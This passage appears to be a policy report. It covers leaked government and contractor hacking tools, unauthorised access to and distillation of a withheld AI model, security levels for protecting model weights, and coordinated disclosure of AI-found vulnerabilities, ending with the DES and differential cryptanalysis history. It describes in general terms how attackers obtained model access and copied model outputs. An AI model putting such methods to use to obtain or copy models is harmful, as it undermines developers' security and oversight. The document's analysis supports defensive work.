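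The WannaCry attack began on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It used EternalBlue to spread ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. The attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official British inquiry into the damage to England's National Health Service (NHS).

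The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, most of which run hospitals. Infections locked staff out of devices at 34 of them, and some of the others shut down their own systems as a precaution. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The damage would have been worse if a security researcher had not activated a "kill switch" in the malware that evening.

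Most of the infected NHS computers ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported and had already released a patch for. The NHS's technology body had sent alerts about the patch in March and April, but it could not force hospitals to install it. It had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Two months' notice was too short for organisations like these, and was about a quarter of the average time Healey reports for installing a fix.

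On 27 June Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, which used the same exploit to destroy data. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) puts the losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion. One was a Pennsylvania healthcare company, which lost systems for heart patients and surgery for about a week and administrative systems for almost a month. Estimates of the worldwide cost run as high as $10 billion, according to CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*. The NSA's exploit does not account for all of this damage, because NotPetya also spread using stolen passwords and could therefore reach patched computers.

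Security experts quoted by Fortune (2017) defended the NSA because it had warned Microsoft a month before the leak. They blamed the agency less than the Shadow Brokers and users who had not installed the patch. This is a fair defence of the agency's actions in early 2017, but the NSA had reason to suspect a larger loss as early as August 2016, when its tools first appeared in public, seven months before the patch.

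Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* compared the theft of the NSA's exploits to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison conveys the danger, but a stolen exploit is harder to notice than a missing missile, and the NSA could make it largely useless by reporting the flaw. A government that keeps an exploit therefore needs a rule for when a suspected theft requires it to tell the software's maker about the flaw.

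### The CIA's Vault 7 files

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of CIA files about hacking tools. Joshua Schulte, a CIA software engineer, had copied the files in 2016. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the leak and other crimes, including possessing child abuse images. No attack on the scale of WannaCry followed the leak, perhaps because WikiLeaks initially held back most of the working code.

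An internal CIA review, part of which a US senator released in 2020, found that employees had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had not kept its most sensitive tools separate from the rest. It also concluded that if a foreign state had taken the files without publishing them, the agency might still have been unaware of the loss.

### Eight exploits from a defence contractor

Peter Williams secretly sold exploits for more than three years. Williams, an Australian, had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency before he became general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant sells hacking tools only to the US government and close allies. The charges in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025) cover seven trade secrets stolen between April 2022 and June 2025 and an eighth passed on that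 summer. All eight were for a buyer in Russia. The US Treasury later identified the buyer as the broker Operation Zero.

*Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (Zetter, 2025) describes the contracts from court documents. Williams signed them under a false name. The first was worth about $240,000, and in one from December 2023 the broker promised $2 million for a single item. The broker promised him more than $4 million in total, but the only payments confirmed in the documents are upfront ones totaling over $1.3 million. Dividing $1.3 million by eight therefore understates the average price the broker had agreed to pay. Like Hacking Team's suppliers, Williams was to get some of the money only if the exploits kept working. He also offered support for $10,000 a month.

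Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, but this did not stop Williams, who was allowed to use the network and could carry files out. When the company learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had one of its components, it put Williams in charge of the internal inquiry, and he continued to sell exploits. Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* that the company fired one of his subordinates after its investigation, and that prosecutors said Williams stood by while the man took the blame.

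Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He also had to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, cryptocurrency and luxury goods. He had admitted causing a loss of $35 million, based on his own estimate for just two of the tools. The court later ordered him to pay the companies $10 million in addition to the forfeiture.

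Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified commercial products, that Williams had chosen those he thought least harmful, and that prosecutors could not show he knew a government would get them. The last point is hard to accept as an excuse, because Williams recognised his own code in use by a South Korean broker. He therefore knew the buyer was passing the tools on, and he then sold that buyer at least one more.

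On the day of the sentence, the US government sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. The Treasury's release, *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale of U.S. Government*, states that the broker had sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. The sanctions freeze any property the targets have in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with them, which may make further sales harder but cannot recover the eight stolen exploits. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026) reports that another sanctioned person is a suspected member of the ransomware gang Trickbot. The US Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) states that Zelenyuk had set up a company in the United Arab Emirates, probably in part to avoid earlier sanctions on Russian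 banks.

### One iPhone toolkit and three kinds of user

Coruna, a set of 23 iPhone exploits arranged in five complete chains, shows how widely such tools can spread. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) reports that a surveillance company's customer was using parts of it in February 2025. That summer, a suspected Russian spy group used the same code against visitors to Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using the whole kit to steal cryptocurrency.

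Apple had fixed one of the main flaws in January 2024, nearly two years before the criminals' campaign, but the criminals could still attack people who had not updated their phones. An exploit too old for a careful intelligence service can therefore remain profitable for a thief who does not mind which phones it works on.

Google could not establish how the kit changed hands. According to Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit. A link with Williams is therefore an obvious possibility, but the court documents do not name the products he sold or mention Coruna.

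### Trusted people and late warnings

Insiders clearly caused two of the three losses. Schulte and Williams both already worked behind their employers' outer defences. It is unknown how the NSA theft happened, and it may not have involved an insider. The FBI arrested an NSA contractor, Harold Martin, in 2016 for taking home an enormous quantity of secret files, but prosecutors never charged him with supplying the Shadow Brokers.

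Warnings to the people at risk came late or not at all. The CIA discovered its loss about a year after Schulte copied the files. Trenchant learned of a leaked component 30 months after Williams first contacted his buyer. The court documents do not name the products his exploits attacked, so users of those products cannot tell whether they were exposed. Even after an owner discovers a theft, it has reasons to stay quiet, because a warning ends its own use of the flaw and reveals that it lost control of it.

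A laboratory has a similar conflict of interest. If someone stole its list of unpatched flaws, it would have to tell the makers of the affected products quickly, even though the news could damage its reputation or share price.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic lost exclusive control over the use of Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few members of a private online forum had gained access on 7 April and used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration backed the account, so the access itself is fairly certain.

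One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that the group guessed where the model was hosted by combining this person's access with information about Anthropic's practices from an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data. The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking, but that claim comes from the same unnamed person, so it is weaker than the evidence of access.

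Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its vendors or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. Nothing suggests that the group copied the weights. Anthropic could therefore end the access, but the group still had access when Bloomberg published its report, two weeks after the announcement.

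David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Even if each partner had only an independent 1% chance of leaking access in a year, there would be a 39% chance of at least one leak among 50 partners and an 87% chance among 200. The 1% is an assumption, but the calculation shows why expanding Project Glasswing made leaks harder to prevent.

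Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model if a random forum could get it. This is much less convincing, because the group had help from someone with legitimate access. Its success doesn't establish what a Chinese agency did, though it does show that a state would not necessarily have needed a brilliant hacker.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also imitate a model without breaking into the developer's computers, by collecting a very large number of the model's answers and training its own model on them. Developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build a competing model.

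In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with all three companies, but it also had direct access to the traffic. Moonshot released Kimi K3 five months later. The accusation does not establish how much of that model's hacking ability came from Claude, and Moonshot's researchers may have developed that ability by other means.

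Distillation gives the copier less than stealing the weights would. The new model learns only from the answers the copier collects, so it may do well on common tasks but still fail at the long work of building an exploit chain. The developer can look for suspicious patterns of use and close the copier's accounts, but it cannot remove what the new model has already learned.

Withholding a model is a strong defence against this kind of copying because a rival needs access to a model to collect its answers. The protection weakens as the developer gives more partners access or sells a filtered version of the same model. That is probably why Anthropic made Fable 5 pass suspected copying attempts to a weaker model.

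### RAND's five security levels

A developer can never reverse a leak of its model's weights. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked the weights of one of Mistral's models. Neither model was especially dangerous, but both leaked through a small group of trusted recipients.

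*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, is the usual standard for protecting weights. It lists 38 possible attack routes and defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A few days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A skilled professional | Several weeks and up to $10,000 |
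| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year and up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion |

The report recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. It also called for programmes to detect disloyal staff and for outside teams to test the defences. Nevo and colleagues judged that no company could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

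Anthropic adopted stronger protections, which it calls ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It described more than a hundred security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Weights are very large files, so the limit gives defenders time to react. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days.

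The ASL-3 standard was meant to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers. It explicitly excluded state programmes that single out Anthropic, and shortly before the release the company also excluded sophisticated insiders. The standard therefore did not aim to meet RAND's level 4, or arguably all of level 3. Under this standard, Anthropic had not promised in 2025 to stop a well-placed thief like Williams.

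In a February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's levels to recommend about level 2 security for models that could greatly help with severe cyberattacks and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. A state agency could probably defeat level 2 without much effort. That level looks too low for a model that can supply a state with new exploits, though it may have suited one that mainly helped amateurs.

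These documents state the companies' aims, which are weaker evidence of security than a successful defence against skilled testers. The public can't measure how much security has improved since, although Anthropic had strong reasons to go beyond its 2025 standard once it had Mythos. The April incident is poor evidence of how well the weights are protected, because RAND's levels concern theft of the weights, and a company could reach level 5 and still let an outsider use its model through a careless vendor.

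AI may also be making RAND's security levels harder to meet. RAND defined attackers partly by how many people and months they could devote to an operation. AI saved XBOW's researchers months of work on their Chrome exploit chain. If attackers can save that much work, a criminal group could attempt operations that RAND expected only from a state, and defences that met level 3 in 2024 might no longer meet it.

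### Whether withholding encourages theft

Some critics of withholding argue that it makes a model more tempting to steal. The argument has some merit, because an intelligence service that could rent a model openly would have less reason to risk a break-in. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) predicts that intelligence services will scramble for new ways into their targets as models like Mythos expose the flaws they have been using. A service losing its old exploits this way would badly want the model responsible.

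The usual reply is that release gives adversaries the capability without any theft, which is true of open weights. Suppose a rival state has a 30% chance of stealing a model during the six months its developer withholds it. If the developer instead published the weights on the first day, the state would be certain to have the model, and criminals would get it too. Even if withholding doubled the state's interest in stealing the model, the state would still be less likely to have it than after an open release.

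The comparison is closer when the alternative to withholding a model is a public service with safeguards. A spy agency would still have a reason to steal the model, because its own copy would be free of refusals and of the developer's monitoring. But some agencies would settle for the public service, as the Chinese group that used Claude Code in 2025 did. If every good model had been private, such a group might have tried harder to steal one.

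Timing weakens the argument that withholding causes theft. A standard state operation on RAND's scale can take a year, but a withheld model may stay only six months ahead of models that anyone can download. A state that waited for the announcement before starting could easily finish too late. It makes more sense to get into a leading laboratory early and stay there, copying each new model as it appears. A state has that incentive whenever the laboratory is ahead, whether the laboratory sells its latest model or withholds it.

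A better argument for release is that a theft may stay secret. When a model is public, defenders know that their enemies have it. If a theft is secret, software makers may think they have months to fix their products while a hostile intelligence service is already using the model against them. A developer that withholds a model can reduce this danger by promising to warn its partners as soon as it has good reason to suspect that someone has copied the weights.

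## Disclosing the flaws that a withheld model finds

A stolen list of flaws becomes nearly worthless once makers have fixed the flaws and users have installed the fixes. The usual way to get flaws fixed is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately and publishes the details after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic followed this practice with the flaws its models found, but on a scale the practice wasn't designed for.

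### From a report to an installed patch

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, outlines the process, which usually has six steps:

1. The finder reports the flaw to the maker, either directly or through a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Some makers run bug bounties, which pay for valid reports.
2. The maker reproduces the problem and confirms that it is a security flaw. An authorised organisation, often the maker itself, reserves a number for it on the CVE list.
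3. The maker writes and tests a patch. In an open-source project this job falls to the maintainers, who are often volunteers.
4. Meanwhile a deadline is running. If it passes without a patch, the finder may publish anyway.
5. The maker releases the patch with a notice about what it fixes, and the CVE record becomes public. Microsoft does this monthly and Oracle quarterly.
6. Users install the patch, or the product updates itself.

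The deadline exists because a maker has little reason to hurry over a flaw that nobody else seems to know about. The CERT Coordination Center has used a 45-day deadline since 2000. The 90-day norm spread after July 2014, when Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, including other companies'. Project Zero's deadline gave every maker time to write and test a patch, but was short enough to embarrass a slow company. In January 2015, the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's planned fix. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* recalls the dispute. Google then added a 14-day grace period for makers whose patch was nearly ready.

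A 90-day deadline works if reports are rare, the software's maker has people who can fix the flaws, and nobody else is likely to find them before they are fixed. If a maker gets three reports a week and has 90 days to fix each flaw, it can have about 39 open at once. A 30-day deadline lowers that to about 13. Under either deadline, the maker has to fix three flaws a week to keep up, and the deadline only determines how large the backlog can get before unfixed flaws become public.

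Some maintainers no longer try to handle every report privately. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues since 26 October 2026 because of the "avalanche" of reports.

### Google and Anthropic shorten their deadlines

Two of the organisations that report the most flaws changed their rules within three days of each other. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the maker had fixed it. The limit drops to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

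Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed on 16 November. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, the company will allow 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise. Its main reason, like Google's, is that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about how long to wait after a patch before publishing a flaw's technical details. Since 2021 Project Zero had waited up to 30 days so that users could install the patch. It has dropped this wait because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately and the delay gives users "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic will still usually wait 30 days, down from 45, before publishing full details. Silvanovich has the better argument about capable attackers, given how quickly models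 now write exploits, but the wait may still delay the least capable ones.

Makers warned Google that if it cut the deadline suddenly, they might fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of more dangerous ones, or decide that they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Google therefore shortened the deadline in stages. Anthropic moves faster but allows more exceptions. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a maker can get 14 more days if it is making progress, and Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days.

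### How Anthropic handled its findings

Project Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco searched their own products, so some findings reached the maker directly. These partners could fix the flaws without telling anyone outside the company. At first, confidentiality agreements also limited what they could share. According to a May report in Tech Brew, Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that partners had requested the agreements and that it had since adapted them.

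Anthropic also searched open-source software itself, and this is the only part that outsiders can measure. Anthropic (2026) publishes the running totals on a dashboard. They cover Mythos Preview and its other Claude models:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
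| Reported to maintainers directly, without it | 3,225 |
| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Six outside security firms reproduce each problem, judge its severity and write the report. This is slow, so Anthropic also sends some findings straight to maintainers, including those who ask to see everything. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project's code and leaves the maintainers to sort the results. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company was still "bottlenecked" on people who could validate findings.

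The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix. It also covers only a sixth of all candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes the ones that look most severe. An analysis cited by Cornelißen found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

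### Proving possession with a hash

Anthropic publishes cryptographic fingerprints for unfixed flaws. It makes each one by running a description of the flaw through a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work out the text from the string. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can run the same function on it and compare the result with the published string. A match proves that Anthropic already had that exact description when it published the string.

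The "date committed" beside each string comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the string went online, so an outsider needs a saved copy of the page to confirm the date. A match doesn't show that the flaw is real or that Anthropic told the maintainer. If a description is short and predictable, someone could guess the wording and test the guess, so a careful holder adds random characters to the description before hashing it.

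The public ledger had 7,349 entries in early November. Before Anthropic reports a flaw to the maintainer, the entry shows only the string and a date. Anthropic adds the severity ratings after it sends the report, and the project's name and the type of bug when the disclosure window closes.

### A private equities process?

Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, compared Project Glasswing to the government's equities review in ChinaTalk's podcast interview *Mythos and National Power*. He called it one of the first attempts by a company to build its own "almost multinational" equities process. Buchanan advises Anthropic, as the programme disclosed, so his praise should count for less than an outsider's. The other guest, Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, supported the project but was more cautious about the results. In his experience, a government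 review works well only when the software's maker acts urgently on what it learns. He looked forward to Anthropic's promised report after 90 days as a good test.

The comparison with an equities board is only partly right. An equities board hears from agencies that want to exploit a flaw and from others that want it fixed. Anthropic's disclosure policy has no option to keep a flaw for use, so the company decides only how soon to report it and to whom. Those decisions still matter, because a company with thousands of findings and too few reviewers is choosing whose users to protect first, and no outside body can overrule it.

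Anthropic publishes much more than the US government does. Its dashboard shows how many findings are waiting at each stage, while the only public appendix on the US process contains a few figures for a single year.

The early results on Sulmeyer's test were poor. In July, Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, noted in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that maintainers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid bugs that Anthropic had reported. By November the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reports had more than tripled.

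### Who can see the unfixed list

Several groups outside Anthropic see parts of the list of flaws before the public does. The six review firms receive the findings they check, and maintainers receive reports about their own projects. If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic's new policy is to take the flaw to an outside coordinator. Financial regulators have pressed privately for findings to circulate beyond the partners, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

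The firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported after their review. Some of these are duplicates, and others may have gone to maintainers directly, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real bugs remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them.

Anthropic's disclosure policy neither promises governments early notice nor rules it out. Governments can also learn of a flaw from the software's maker. China requires makers to report flaws to the government within 48 hours, so a private report to a Chinese maker may soon reach a state that hacks foreign networks. The NSA might not need Anthropic's list of flaws, because it has used Mythos and could search the same open-source code to find many of them itself. Keeping the list secret therefore protects users mainly from attackers who do not have a comparable model.

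### What happened to the partners' software

The best evidence on the partners comes from Mosk's study, published in November 2026. It compares 13 companies and organisations that had early access (the eleven launch partners, Anthropic and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from its models. The data cover about 177,000 public vulnerabilities from January 2024 to October 2026. Mosk measured how much each group's disclosures changed after the launch and attributed the difference to access. This inference is valid only if disclosures from the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. They had done so in the months before the partners got the model, and a test using a false launch date a year earlier found no effect.

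Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, each publishing about 36 more flaws per month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their previous level. The firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, though one of Mosk's measures starts only when somebody reserves a CVE number, so it would miss any time a report sat unread before then.

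Independent researchers also changed what they worked on. Those who had searched only the partners' code before the launch reported 57% fewer flaws in it afterward and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. Mosk counts only public credits, so a researcher who began selling flaws to an exploit broker would appear to find fewer. But researchers were as likely as before to report at least one flaw in a given month, so there is no sign that many began selling flaws secretly.

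Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Mosk suggests that defenders were reaching flaws before attackers did. However, the number of exploited flaws did not change, and if a firm publishes twice as many flaws while attackers exploit the same number, the exploited share halves. The study is therefore good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but much weaker evidence that the partners suffered fewer attacks.

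Mosk lists other limits. The Chinese firms operate under different disclosure rules. They also had AI models of their own, so the study measures the advantage of Mythos Preview over weaker tools. A second comparison, with 26 large firms outside China, had to end in May because some of those firms may have received the model in June. The data do not show whether users installed the patches. Anthropic had chosen some of the world's richest software makers, which were the most likely to cope with a large number of findings.

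### What happened to open-source software

The open-source results look worse. On 9 November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic's ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed, and that Anthropic had yet to report 193. The remaining entries were 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals.

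Anthropic's dashboard gives 629 patched flaws for the same date. Cornelißen explains that the 217 are entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of repair, but it is still only an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in discrediting a rival's claims, but its figures match the ledger. Some of its conclusions go too far. It compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, although nobody had told maintainers about most of them. It also stresses that the ledger gained 4,613 entries and only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November. If Anthropic reported those flaws around the time it listed them, their 90 days had not yet run out. Attackers have exploited only two of 442 CVEs credited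 to Anthropic, which VulnCheck treats as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but successful disclosure would produce the same result.

The criticism is strongest on deadlines. In June, VulnCheck found ten flaws that were still secret after Anthropic's 90-day limit had passed. In November, Anthropic confirmed that some high- and critical-severity reports were overdue and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days, until mid-December. The extension may have been kind to the maintainers and their users, but a deadline that the finder does not enforce puts little pressure on anyone. Enforcing it now could make many unfixed flaws public at once.

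The new deadlines will not cover AI findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. This exemption is sensible because the findings may be wrong, but it could leave a real flaw among them secret and unfixed indefinitely.

### OpenAI's approach and the PHP flaws

OpenAI started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits in June 2026 to reduce the burden on maintainers. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers check each finding before a maintainer sees it, then help write and test the fix. In the first week, the teams submitted 64 proposed code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects (Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026)). These figures don't show how many fixes the maintainers accepted.

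A harder case followed in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a serious flaw in it, and another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. The response took two months. In October, OpenAI drew on the experience to produce a five-stage plan. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the plan.

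Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and build a fix, using AI models to look for ways around the fix. They then warn the organisations that need time to prepare, such as hosting companies and firms that can block attacks at the network level. Next they bring in governments, then tell more operators, and finally release the patch and help people install it. Maintainers decide who hears early based on each organisation's protective role, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret.

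This works better than a private report to one maker when the flaw is in a component that thousands of products use. But anyone warned early could leak or misuse the information, and OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". In the PHP case, OpenAI and its partners told CISA, two White House bodies (the national cyber director's office and a group called the Super Intelligence Force) and unnamed international partners before publication. Zorz does not list the NSA among them. Because the maintainers already knew about the flaws, the American equities charter would not have required a review before an agency used them.

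### Gold Eagle and its critics

The US government wants a more permanent role. Its June executive order called for a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI, which it launched on 14 July 2026 as Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle is supposed to stop participants from scanning the same software twice, check their findings, remove duplicates and help decide what to patch first. Reports arrive through VINCE, a system the CERT Coordination Center already uses.

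Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, which limits what it can do. Moussouris points out that it can coordinate only its own members, while researchers elsewhere will go on scanning what they like. She also doubts that a central body can rank patches for everyone, because a hospital and a bank depend on different systems. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that most people would still go to a product's maker first. Alex Stamos, a security executive, saw no need for the government to step in and would rather rebuild CISA. Lorenc and Moussouris both have a commercial interest, since Chainguard runs a competing project and Moussouris sells advice on disclosure. But Lorenc saw some value in Gold Eagle's ability to tell operators how to protect themselves, and Moussouris saw some in filtering reports before they reach maintainers.

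Moussouris's most serious warning is that a single database of unpatched flaws would be a "bug jackpot" for a foreign intelligence service. The 2015 break-in at Mozilla shows that thieves look for such lists. She also told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center can't afford enough analysts, so dangerous reports could sit in that database for weeks or months.

### Keeping the clearinghouse out of offensive work

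American agencies could also misuse the list. The executive order directed the Treasury to consult the NSA's director when setting up the clearinghouse, as Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) explains. The NSA has defensive expertise that Gold Eagle needs, but it also breaks into foreign networks. No public evidence shows that it has used a submitted flaw for an attack, though no publicly known rule forbids it.

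A flaw that is about to be patched can still be useful to an agency, which needs it to work only once to leave an implant behind. If the list included a flaw the agency had been keeping secret, the agency would know to use it before the patch came out. It might also ask for a delay, or steer members away from a product it was exploiting by using the clearinghouse's power to coordinate scanning.

A rule to prevent this would have to limit what agencies may do with the information, whatever the submitter's contract says. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a partial precedent. It let the government use threat information shared by companies only for listed purposes, mostly defence and action against certain crimes. A similar rule for Gold Eagle could forbid any agency to delay the repair of a submitted flaw for intelligence reasons, or to exploit the flaw until a set time after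 the patch. Staff who handle submissions would have to work separately from those who plan operations, and an inspector general would need to check who had opened each report.

Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because an agency could say that it had found the flaw itself, perhaps with the same model. To help settle such claims, the agency could give the inspector general a hash of each flaw on the day it found it. If a submitted flaw had no earlier matching entry, the agency would have to treat it as coming from the clearinghouse. The inspector would still need cleared experts to recognise the same flaw in two different descriptions, but the agency could not invent an earlier discovery.

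Submitters could also protect themselves by telling the maker first and giving Gold Eagle the technical details only when a flaw needs national coordination. The clearinghouse would then hold fewer secrets for anyone to steal or exploit, though it would be less useful for spotting duplicate reports.

### Where coordinated disclosure fits

Coordinated disclosure suits flaws in supported products whose makers can fix them and deliver the fixes to users. Chrome is close to the ideal case because Google has the staff to write patches and can push them out automatically. For a product like this, more reports and shorter deadlines should make users safer.

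Disclosure works less well when a few volunteers maintain the software. These volunteers answered most of Anthropic's reports but had fixed only a small share by November, so they probably need tested patches and paid help more than another list of bugs. OpenAI's approach addresses this, though it needs skilled engineers for every project.

If the maker no longer exists, there is nobody to report to. Sulmeyer raised the case of a flaw in software that its company stopped supporting years ago and whose developers have all left. Even if someone else wrote a patch, users might have no way to receive it. Power stations and other infrastructure can run for months or years without a break in which to install an update, even if the supplier is active. Other flaws lie in a shared technical standard, so many makers may have to change their products together. Anthropic's policy allows for longer timelines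 in such cases, because publishing after 30 days would tell attackers about a weakness that nobody could yet remove.

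## Disclosing discoveries that cannot be patched quickly

Thousands of products share the same few encryption methods, so someone who finds a weakness in a method has no single maker to tell. Standards bodies have to choose a replacement, programmers have to build it into browsers, bank cards and satellites, and both ends of a connection have to support it. In 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers that could break much of today's encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a June executive order gave US agencies until 2035 to finish switching. The most important systems have to change how they exchange keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031.

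A 30-day deadline is of little use when the repair takes years. Governments and cryptographers have argued over discoveries that take this long to fix since the 1970s, and the NSA has been involved in most of the disputes.

### The secret behind the DES cipher

In the mid-1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. It scrambles data in 16 rounds, using eight lookup tables called S-boxes. By 1974, IBM's designers had discovered that a technique now called differential cryptanalysis could break many ciphers of this type.

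An attacker who uses the technique encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in the same chosen bits, then compares the results. If the tables are poorly chosen, certain differences between the results appear more often than they would by chance. The attacker guesses part of the key, works backwards through the last round, and keeps the guess that best reproduces the expected pattern.

IBM chose tables that resisted the attack and, after talking to the NSA, kept its reasons secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in a 1994 article in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* that publishing the design rules would have revealed the attack and weakened the American advantage over other countries in cryptography.

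The secret lasted about 16 years. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, found the technique independently and published it in 1990. Their best attack on DES, published two years later, needed 2⁴⁷ chosen messages of eight bytes each, or about a million gigabytes of data, so it posed no practical danger. DES users had therefore benefited from a secret that only IBM and the NSA knew, while people who relied on other ciphers had not. Japanese engineers published a cipher called FEAL in 1987 without knowing about the technique, and differential attacks broke it easily.

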